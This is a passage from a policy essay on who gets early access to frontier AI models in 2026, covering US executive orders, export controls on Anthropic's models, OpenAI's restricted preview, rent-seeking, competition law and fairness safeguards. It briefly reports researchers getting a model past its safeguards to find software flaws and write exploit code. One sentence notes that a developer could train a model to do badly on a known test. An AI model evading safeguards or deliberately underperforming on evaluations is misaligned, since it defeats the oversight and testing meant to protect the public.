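3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from release to the partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. It sets no limit on how long the partners may then have the model to themselves. The public would wait 114 days if the government took its full 30 days and the partners then had 12 weeks, the window favoured in Landolt and colleagues' game for Mythos Preview with a single flaw to fix.

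The law firm A&O Shearman pointed out that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. A separate section directs federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate", but it doesn't put those organisations on the partner list. The order also includes the usual clause that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a rejected organisation couldn't sue under it.

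The government's 30-day period of early access was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The difference matters if open-weight developers in China advance at the same speed regardless of what American companies release. Their models trail American ones by about four to seven months, so 30 days would use up 14% to 25% of that lead before any software maker outside government had the model, and 90 days would have used up 43% to 75%. The true loss is probably smaller, because companies test their own models before launch and those tests can overlap with the government's.

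One clause of the order provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a requirement for government permission to develop or release a model. This limits what officials can do under the order's section on frontier models. It does not affect their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after launching the two models. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department require a single company to get an export licence for a product without writing a general rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, including its own foreign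 employees. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". News Times (2026), citing a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg, reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened civil and criminal penalties.

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't sort its customers by nationality in that time, so it blocked access for everyone.

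Nationality would have been a crude criterion even if passports could be checked reliably. For example, the rule barred a Canadian engineer protecting an American hospital but allowed an American fraudster. It was better suited to the government's stated concern than to preventing crime in general. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). But intelligence services are also the kind of user most able to evade the rule through an American front company or a stolen account.

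The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's main backers and sells its models. They had got Fable 5 to point out software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how an attacker could use a flaw. Anthropic repeated the tests and found that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University and former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity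 review* (2026).

According to the administration, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to take it seriously. That would explain the administration's anger better than it explains the remedy. Demanding better safeguards would have addressed the flaw directly, and such a safeguard ended the dispute when Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

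The legal basis was also uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog treats it as an open question whether a company "exports" anything when someone abroad prompts its model and gets a reply. Anthropic complied without waiting for the question to be settled.

On 26 June Lutnick restored some users' access to Mythos 5 with a new letter that dropped the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He called the organisations "certain trusted partners" (Reddie, 2026), and Quartz put their number at roughly 100. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

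For four days, only those on a cabinet secretary's list could use Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

Anthropic announced the same day that it would give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and to their safeguards, assign staff to work beside government testers, and set aside compute for government research. It said these commitments built on existing work. Outsiders can't tell how many of them it would have made without the directive.

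### OpenAI's twenty customers

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it gave a limited preview to about 20 customers, whom it did not name.

Accounts of who chose these customers differ. OpenAI's announcement said that the government had requested the limit and that the company had shared the partners' participation with officials, which could simply mean it sent them a list. According to Park (2026), in *The Federal Gate*, chief executive Sam Altman told employees in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's control to his own staff, so officials probably did approve each customer, though the memo doesn't show whether they rejected any.

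OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said it shouldn't become the normal way to release models. OpenAI judged that Sol, the strongest version, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold. But the company acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks, particularly in combination with other tools, and gave this as a reason for releasing it in phases.

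The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began. The software industry takes 63 days on average to fix a flaw, so the 20 preview customers could not have fixed much in that time. The preview may have been useful as a last round of testing, but it was far too short to give defenders a useful head start.

### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

The June order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm any that are found and decide which patches should come first. The administration launched it in July as Gold Eagle. It could help with the problem Glasswing ran into, when too many reports reached too few maintainers.

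CNBC reported a much larger government role, citing one person familiar with the matter who said companies would need federal approval before bringing partners into a launch. That requirement would cover the member lists of Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Quartz relayed the report and quoted a White House official who denied it: "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

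The text of the order supports the official on one point, because it assigns the clearinghouse work on flaws and patches and leaves the choice of partners to the framework for reviewing models. The Next Web described the same division. Since October, however, Anthropic and the government have jointly reviewed applicants for the highest tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, where Glasswing's members now sit. CNBC's source may have named the wrong office but been roughly right that officials would take part in choosing partners.

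The framework was due within 60 days of the order. On 3 August a White House official said it was complete but did not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff showed it to companies the next day, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody else would see it. Fortune (2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies present.

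What outsiders know of the contents comes mostly from people briefed at those meetings, whom Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* cites:

| Subject | Reported content |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
| Open models | Excluded, with no restriction on them after release |
| The 30-day review | High-security storage, limits on which employees can use the model, detailed logs |
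| Reviewers | Officials from several offices rather than one agency |
| Version to submit | As close as possible to the one the company will release |
| Trusted partners | Unclear, including whether foreign governments can qualify |

The definition seems to be wider than the one in the order, which covered only cybersecurity. It also leaves developers able to avoid the review by publishing a model's weights, the only kind of release that neither the developer nor the government can reverse. Commercial interest will stop most American companies from doing this with their best model, but the framework does not discourage it.

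Keeping the test secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers might learn from a published threshold which abilities worry the NSA most. It is harder to see a security reason for hiding how companies become partners, and a water company can't apply to the programme without knowing its requirements. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described confusion outside the administration about membership, which it called perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America.

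Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticised the decision to keep the framework private. Stan (2026) reported that a coalition of left and right asked the White House in early September to publish it. Officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

### The position in December 2026

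The administration's next agreement with the companies covered control of their own models. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) jointly committed to stronger internal controls, outside audits and review by an independent board committee. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", a phrase Duball quotes in the title of *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The agreement has no announced means of enforcement.

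In early December the companies and a White House task force added deadlines to the pledges. Each company is to hire an external auditor and form a team to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An auditor might check whether a company applied its access rules fairly, but the reported deadlines don't require it.

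None of this settles who counts as a trusted partner. In late 2026, companies did much of the choosing through their own programmes. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon in October to defenders in its Fairwind programme, and Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale in November. It isn't publicly known whether the government had either model for its 30 days beforehand.

### Voluntary scheme or licence

The White House maintains that it doesn't approve releases and that companies deal with it by choice. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, disagrees in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It argues that no single step created a licence, but that the government now sets the standard for a model, influences who gets it early and signals when everyone else may have it. It also argues that the directive against Anthropic showed other companies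 what could happen if they refused, so their later consent wasn't freely given.

The two positions are easier to judge one arrangement at a time:

| Arrangement | Could the company lawfully refuse? | Who chose the users? |
|---|---|---|
| British testing since 2023 | Yes | The company |
| Directive of 12 June | No | Commerce Department, by nationality |
| Return of Mythos 5 on 26 June | No | Commerce Department, by list |
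| GPT-5.6 preview | Apparently | OpenAI, with government approval |
| Framework of August | Yes, under the June order | Company and government together |
| Anthropic's top security tier since October | Apparently | Anthropic and the government together |

The official's denial is wrong in the case of Anthropic in June. The company needed a licence in the ordinary legal sense and would have faced penalties for serving a foreign customer without one. The think tank calls this requirement a stark contradiction of the June order. That is slightly overstated, because the order's clause about licences covers only one section and the directive used export law. The distinction would have made little practical difference to Anthropic, which had 90 minutes to switch off its best product.

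OpenAI's case supports the think tank's claim less directly. The company had a launch ready and cancelled it at the government's request, two weeks after its rival received an order. Altman presented the change as bad news. The timing makes fear of a similar order a plausible motive but doesn't prove it. OpenAI also said that a phased release suited the model's risks, and companies go along with officials for many reasons, including the hope of government contracts.

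There is less evidence from after July. It would strongly support the White House if a company released a model against the government's wishes and went unpunished, while a second directive against a company that declined to take part would strongly support the critics. No company seems to have done either, so for now the framework looks like a request that few developers would want to refuse.

Government selection in some ways gives companies fewer procedural protections than a licence would. Someone refused a licence to run a pharmacy can usually read the standard, learn the reason and appeal. Anthropic, which wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, complained in June that the directive lacked the transparent and fair process a statute could provide. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure,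 court review and perhaps a congressional override. The Center accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos.

The paper's examples of abuse are hypothetical. In one, officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one. In another, they delay a model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The paper offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but without a published list or criteria, outsiders could not detect it if it had.

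### What officials may know that companies don't

The best argument for government selection is that intelligence agencies hold information a company can't get. They may know which suppliers a foreign intelligence service has already broken into, or which utility it plans to attack. A company choosing users by their reach, as Anthropic did for Glasswing, could give its strongest model to an organisation whose network already contained an intruder.

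Suppose a company picks 50 partners from 100 good candidates, and foreign spies are inside five of the 100 without the company knowing. The chance that it picks none of the five is

50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × 47/97 × 46/96 = 2.8%

so it will almost certainly admit at least one. An agency that knew about all five could remove them, and might be unable to explain why without revealing how it found out.

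This example supports letting officials veto particular candidates, but it gives them much less reason to choose the other 50, because secret knowledge of intruders doesn't help anyone compare a bank with a browser maker. Agencies that know which sectors an enemy is preparing to attack could also help with the selection by asking a company to move certain utilities up its list. In both cases the company could still publish its general criteria.

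The argument also depends on agencies pooling what they know. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the action against Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Lutnick may still have had classified reports. But the evidence Anthropic saw was a demonstration, which ordinary models could repeat, and a decision made without consulting other agencies is a poor example of the government's superior knowledge.

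The NSA has a further conflict of interest. It protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones, and it can use unrepaired flaws to do so. A month of exclusive access to a model that finds such flaws helps with both missions. Officials who wanted to keep a flaw for spying might prefer partners who were unlikely to find it. There is no public evidence that this has affected any choice of partners. The order requires the government to protect the models and respect limits on their use, but it names no independent body to check compliance.

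Outsiders can check the government's selection of early users even when its reasons are secret. Judges already read classified evidence in private, and inspectors or congressional committees with security clearance could compare the partner list with the intelligence behind it. They could also publish how many candidates officials had removed, without naming those candidates.

*White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that the government told CAISI, the American testing body, in June to stop publishing evaluations of advanced models. If so, the ban had exceptions, because CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 the following month. Outsiders can therefore read an official American assessment of a Chinese model's abilities, but may not get one for the models whose users the government helps to choose.

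### Restricting findings instead of a model

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide who should see the weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. They told the government. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

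The companies answered on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Restricting access to a finding disrupts ordinary customers far less than delaying the model's launch, because they can still use the model for other work. But it is much harder to enforce. A developer can limit or close an account, but it can't take back a method that someone has already read, and that method may fit on a few pages. The first recipients therefore need to be people who can help with the repair. For a weakness in a widely used form of encryption, that group quickly grows from the designers of the standard to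 everyone who maintains software built on it.

Secrecy also fails once someone else makes the same discovery. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, the time available for repairs depends on how soon another laboratory's model finds the same weaknesses, which neither the two companies nor the NSA can control.

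## Effects on those left out and on competition

Anthropic's first list of Glasswing partners, announced in April 2026, included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks but left out many of their competitors. A restriction meant to keep a dangerous model from criminals can therefore also affect which companies win contracts and which countries can defend themselves.

### The rent from early access

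When access is worth more to a chosen user than it costs them, economists call the difference a rent. If a security company would earn an extra $1.2 million from three months of early access and pay $200,000 for the tokens, its rent would be $1 million. Anthropic charges the same for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2, so approved customers keep whatever extra value they get from having fewer safeguards.

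Now suppose ten such companies want a single place. Each can spend money on consultants, lobbyists and polished proposals. In a model the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If a company spends x and the other nine together spend S, its expected gain is

$1,000,000 × x / (x + S) − x

If the other nine spend $90,000 each, the tenth does best by spending $90,000 too. It then has a 10% chance of a $1 million rent, so it expects to come out $10,000 ahead. If it spends nothing it gains nothing, and if it spends $200,000 it loses about $2,000 on average. The more companies compete, the more of the rent they use up:

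| Companies competing | Each spends | Total spending | Expected gain per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 10 | $90,000 | $900,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $9,900 | $990,000 | $100 |

An auction would at least give the money to the model's maker. A lottery among qualified companies would cost very little and leave each of the ten with an expected gain of $100,000. Real contests probably waste less than this one, because some of the spending is useful. A company that replaces weak logins to meet Anthropic's security requirements is safer even if Anthropic turns it down. The waste also shrinks with the rent, so a maker can reduce lobbying by admitting more users or shortening the head start.

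By early June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Security vendors, researchers and infrastructure operators were scrambling to get frontier models into their products. Nobody has published what the lobbying cost, and some of it was probably ordinary talk between a supplier and its customers. Anthropic had by then extended access to more than 200 companies and governments, but it had wanted to expand anyway, so this doesn't show that the lobbying worked.

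### Do AI companies pick winners?

Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and according to Axios they now also compete on access to models. Access could matter a great deal, because GPT-5.6-Cyber completes nearly all of the defensive requests that GPT-5.6 Sol almost always fails. A vendor without approval can't close that gap by hiring better engineers, though it can try another company's model or an open-weight one. In June it was still unclear whether chosen companies would build products that others couldn't match. Glasswing's members have since found many flaws, but that is little evidence of whether they have taken customers from excluded competitors.

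Financial ties make the choice of members harder to trust. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested billions in Anthropic. All four were among Glasswing's 11 named outside partners. They also make software and hardware that much of the world depends on, so they would have qualified under Anthropic's stated criterion even without investing. OpenAI has a similar conflict of interest. Its start-up fund invested in Harvey, a legal technology company that uses OpenAI's models, which gives OpenAI a reason to treat Harvey better than other legal start-ups, though the paper doesn't show that it has done so.

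### When a company may refuse a rival

AI companies increasingly sell finished products as well as models, so they compete with some of their customers. Cursor, a programming tool, relied largely on Anthropic's models when Anthropic launched its own tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. By early 2026, Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026).

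Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. Google and OpenAI have narrower bans, aimed at people who develop competing models. Anthropic's wording could also cover a coding or legal application, as Brookings points out, so many of its customers depend on Anthropic not enforcing the ban.

Anthropic has cut off competitors several times. In 2025 it ended most of the access of Windsurf, a coding start-up, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The decision also hurt Windsurf as a competitor of Claude Code. Windsurf had little warning. TechTalks' *OpenAI’s Cursor cutoff makes the ultimate business case for open-source AI* (2026) describes how Windsurf asked free users to supply their own access keys and heavily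 discounted Google's Gemini. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself, which had been comparing Claude with its own models before launching GPT-5. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had been using Claude through Cursor.

American law mostly allows AI companies to refuse access to their rivals. The Sherman Act restricts what a company with monopoly power may do alone, but in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist usually has no duty to help its rivals. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains had ended a joint ticket with the fourth and refused to sell it lift tickets even at full retail price. The Court upheld the verdict against the owner, which had given up sales without showing a good business reason. Few AI companies would be in that position, because they can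 usually cite misuse or copying as a reason. They would face more legal risk if two of them agreed to cut off the same customer, since the law treats joint boycotts more harshly than a refusal by one company.

European law is stricter, but only for dominant companies. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids them from abusing their position. Under the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a refusal to supply is usually an abuse only if the product is indispensable, the refusal would eliminate competition and the company has no objective justification. In 2025 the EU's top court relaxed this test in a case about Google's Android Auto. It held that a dominant company that has opened a platform to outside developers may have to let in a competitor's app even if the platform isn't indispensable. AI companies also open their models to outside developers, but the court has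 not ruled on whether its reasoning applies to them.

Dominance would be hard to prove. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that at the end of 2025 Anthropic received 40% of business spending on AI models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The European Commission's guidance treats dominance as unlikely below a 40% market share. However, a regulator could define a narrower market, such as models that will write exploits for approved defenders, where a customer may have only two or three suppliers.

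Competition law is also slow. The Commission opened its case about Google favouring its own shopping service in 2010, and the last appeal ended in 2024. Ramzanali and Rajan describe a possible "serial monopoly", in which one company after another leads for the few months after a major release. They argue that early leads can grow into lasting control of a market. If so, a head start could harm competition long before a court ruled on it.

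### OpenAI's decision on Cursor

SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy the company behind Cursor for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models, and proposed 12 November as the final date. It would not supply any new models before then, including its forthcoming Astra.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It cites a breach by Twitter after Musk bought it, and Musk's sworn admission that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it gave the longest notice the contract allowed, which came to about 11 weeks.

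Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Musk replied "I couldn't care less", but Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, said Cursor was in talks with OpenAI. Truell also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, and that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be neutral. Within hours, Anthropic promised more compute for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic also competes with Cursor, but it rents a data centre from SpaceX.

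The case suggests that a refusal does limited harm when the customer has alternatives. Cursor already offered Claude, Gemini and xAI's Grok. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) noted that the decision would have hurt Cursor more in June, before it and xAI jointly released Grok 4.5. But losing a supplier can weaken a customer's position with the others. The analyst firm IDC (2026) expected Cursor to become more dependent on Anthropic.

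Individual developers could keep some access. OpenAI told them to use their own API key, install its Codex tool inside Cursor, or go through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock. Personal keys worked for chat and for agents running on the developer's own computer, but not for autocomplete, background agents or automatic model selection. The same guidance listed 12 November as a proposed date that the two companies had not yet confirmed.

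OpenAI's stated reason is believable, given what Musk admitted in court. The decision also gives developers a reason to switch to Codex, which competes with Cursor. OpenAI would have a strong defence under American law, even though it was ending a relationship of nearly four years. It had a contractual right to cancel, a documented reason, and a market share well below that of a monopoly.

European developers have little more protection. EU rules let cloud customers leave a provider on two months' notice and take their data with them within 30 days. But The Next Web pointed out that the rules don't help customers whose provider drops them. It is also unsettled whether access to an AI model counts as a cloud service under these rules.

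The owner of a popular coding tool could also shut out other companies' models. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, warned that OpenAI might do this if it bought Windsurf. Another ProMarket article argued that the courts should block SpaceX's purchase of Cursor. SpaceX could make Grok the default in Cursor and make Claude less prominent, which would affect more developers than OpenAI's departure.

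Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule modelled on net neutrality for internet providers. Under the rule, an AI company could not unreasonably discriminate in price, speed or quality between similarly situated customers, and its own products would count as customers. The company could still refuse criminals or slow down spammers. The rule would probably have helped Windsurf, which lost access because of who might buy it. Cursor would have had a weaker claim, since OpenAI could cite earlier breaches by companies belonging to Cursor's new owner.

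The rule would also affect programmes like Glasswing. If two security vendors had equally good protections and protected similar numbers of people, Anthropic would have to admit both or explain why it treated them differently. The word "unreasonably" is the difficulty, because a safety exception wide enough to cover Mythos could also let a company disguise a commercial refusal as a safety decision. Someone outside the company would therefore need to examine its reasons. Brookings supports the idea but in March thought Congress was unlikely to pass it.

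### Leicht's argument that access will narrow

Countries face a harder version of Cursor's problem, because most of the leading closed models come from companies under one government. Anton Leicht argued in *Cut Off* (May 2026) that three trends would together reduce access to frontier models for everyone outside a small American circle.

Security is a growing reason to restrict access. Companies hold dangerous models back from the public, and they also fear that competitors will copy their models through distillation. If a competitor can copy a model within six months, its developer has only that long to recover the cost of research. Leicht therefore expected stricter identity checks and more restrictions by country.

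Scarce compute also gives foreign buyers much less bargaining power than they have with ordinary software. A software company can sell one more licence at almost no cost, so it welcomes every willing buyer, but serving a frontier model to one more country takes chips away from someone else. Leicht didn't expect efficiency to solve this. It makes last year's abilities cheap, but a business or a defender competing against users of the newest model needs the newest model too.

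The last is American policy. Once officials oversee access for security reasons, they can use that oversight for other purposes, such as winning a trade dispute. Leicht also thought American firms might get American tokens first during a shortage.

Events soon supported part of this. The June order set up a sequence close to the one Leicht had described, and the export-control directive cut off foreign users shortly afterwards. But the controls lasted only 18 days, and Anthropic has since put Fable 5.2 on general sale.

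The evidence on cost is also less discouraging. Leicht wrote that frontier abilities had been getting more expensive for years, but Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview in April and $8 for the better Mythos 5.2 in November, 68% less. Hard tasks can use many more tokens, so the cost of a finished task may have fallen less. The argument about compute now looks weaker than it did in May, and the argument about American policy looks stronger.

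### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht would start by removing the reasons for restricting access. Governments could make their countries less vulnerable to cyberattacks and biological threats, and AI companies could get better at detecting distillation. More data centres everywhere would ease the shortage. Countries that want to host American models would have to protect their data centres against theft.

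In the most original proposal, an American ally would offer an AI company cheap energy and favourable terms for a data centre in return for a contract guaranteeing access to the company's frontier models. If the company broke the contract, the host country could cut off the power, leaving the company with an expensive data centre it couldn't use. If the US government ordered the company to break the contract, it would face angry lobbying from the American technology industry.

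The company would want payment for taking this risk. Suppose the $10 billion data centre would be worthless without power and has a 5% chance each year of losing power because of an American order. The expected loss is $500 million a year, so the host's energy discount would have to be worth at least that much. A small country might find this too expensive unless it shared the cost with others.

The contract would also give little protection in the first days of a dispute. No energy contract could have persuaded Anthropic to defy the June directive and risk criminal penalties. The guarantee is more likely to deter a company from giving its chips to better customers, or to make officials hesitate before issuing an order. Leicht accepted that middle powers would need other options in case the guarantees failed.

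### What the excluded obtained

Some foreign organisations gained access by asking or waiting, though with no promise that it would last. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly joined Glasswing in its June expansion. JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic had named in April. A bank outside the programme could buy a security product from a member, or wait until June for Fable 5 and accept its stricter safeguards.

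Diplomacy achieved less. European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and President Trump at the G7 summit in Évian while the June directive was in force. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, they did not discuss the directive and the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Technology and security executives also signed a letter asking the administration to lift the controls. The administration did so on 30 June, but the new safeguard Anthropic had built by then probably mattered more than the letter.

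Other governments are trying to depend less on American companies. The European Commission has announced a package on technological sovereignty that includes more computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI doubts that such projects will bring real independence, and a model announced in 2026 can't replace one that a hospital is using now.

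Poorer countries are more likely to build on open-weight models. Singapore's national programme uses Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. RUSI warns that American restrictions could therefore increase China's influence. This is plausible, but some of RUSI's examples are poor evidence that countries are reacting to the restrictions. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February, two months before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Cost, language and control over data were already good reasons to choose an open model.

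RUSI also sees a danger to the AI companies, which it calls capture. Without a common standard for access, each company negotiates alone with Washington, and one that has just lost a dispute with the government will find it hard to refuse the next request. Companies also have a reason to agree, because a close relationship can bring government contracts. Companies that agree for this reason are seeking rents from the government, much as security vendors seek rents from AI companies.

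### When exclusion is worth its cost

None of this means that companies should always release a model to everyone at once. Suppose 100,000 firms would each gain $500 a month from unrestricted access, so each month of delay costs them $50 million in total. Immediate release would add a 2% chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage, and a three-month delay would give defenders enough time to prevent it:

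- Cost of a three-month delay: 3 × $50 million = $150 million
- Expected damage avoided: 2% × $10 billion = $200 million

The delay is worth $50 million, but if the added risk were 1%, it would lose $50 million. The length of the delay matters as much. Once defenders have made their repairs, another month of waiting still costs $50 million, but if it reduces the chance of the attack by only 0.2 percentage points, it avoids just $20 million of damage.

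Excluded companies may also overstate the loss to society. If a vendor with early access takes a $1 million contract from an equally good vendor without it, the excluded vendor loses the revenue, but the customer still gets the work. Customers are harmed later if repeated exclusion drives good vendors out of business and leaves fewer to choose from.

Open-weight models limit the loss further, since they trail the best closed models by months rather than years. RUSI adds that tools and skill can matter as much as the model. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and its own software to automate most of an attack on about 30 targets. Skilled defenders can get more from an older model in the same way. But open models also weaken the case for restriction, because attackers can download them too. Excluding honest users is easiest to justify early, when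 nobody else offers the same ability, and for dangers that defenders can reduce in the time available.

### Safeguards against arbitrary choice

Even a justified restriction can treat applicants unfairly. Five safeguards would help, and existing programmes have parts of some of them:

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Main drawback | Where something like it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Refusal for an unrelated reason | Attackers learn what to fake | Cyber Verification Program, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, NAIRR |
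| Reasons for refusal | Uncorrected factual mistakes | Staff time, hints to attackers | No clear example |
| Appeal | A single reviewer's error or bias | Delay | Cyber Verification Program, which allows a new application |
| Outside body | Favour to customers, investors or allies | Depends on the maker to supply the model | NAIRR, for models already on sale |
| Fixed end date | A restriction that outlasts its purpose | The danger may remain | The 30-day government stage in the June order |

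Publishing the criteria for access is the easiest remedy, and the Cyber Verification Program shows that a company can state detailed requirements even for dangerous work. The company can still keep secret how it detects false documents. The White House has not published its criteria for trusted partners. A coalition of more than 25 members, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked for the framework in September. According to Stan, the coalition argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest AI companies, which have seen the rules and can prepare for them.

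Anthropic doesn't give reasons when it rejects researchers' applications for free credits. That is understandable for a $1,000 award, but withholding reasons is harder to defend when access affects whether a company can compete. A short standard reason, such as "business registered less than a year ago", would take seconds to send and reveal nothing to attackers beyond what is in the published rules. It would also make inconsistent decisions easier to spot.

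An appeal should go to someone who did not make the first decision. Under the Cyber Verification Program, a refused applicant can try again after seven days, but Anthropic makes the second decision too. Independent appeals need not take much staff time. In the earlier screening example, the checks wrongly refused 990 legitimate applicants. If 200 of them appealed and each case took an hour, one full-time reviewer could hear them all in five weeks.

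An outside body would deal with conflicts of interest most directly. NAIRR already fills this role for commercially available models. The US government takes part in the review for Anthropic's top security tier, but it is not neutral because it has interests of its own. The EU's AI Act offers a partial precedent by stating publicly when the EU's AI Office may demand information about a general-purpose model or evaluate it. Those powers cover testing rather than the choice of users, but RUSI contrasts their published basis with the classified threshold in the American order.

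Fixed end dates for exclusive access are the most neglected safeguard. The June order sets none for the partners' exclusive period, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have announced one when it launched its cybersecurity programme. A maker could set a date at launch and extend it only by publishing a reason, such as the number of important flaws still unrepaired. Attackers might plan for the date, but they can also plan for the release of an open-weight model. A known date would let excluded companies plan, and would reduce the gains from exclusive access that make lobbying for it worthwhile.

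RUSI acknowledges that governments restrict access faster than standards bodies develop standards. It therefore suggests starting with a shared vocabulary, minimum disclosure and published criteria, and leaving formal standards for later. Appeals also need to be quick. If a head start lasts three months, an applicant who wins an appeal after three months gains nothing until the next model arrives.
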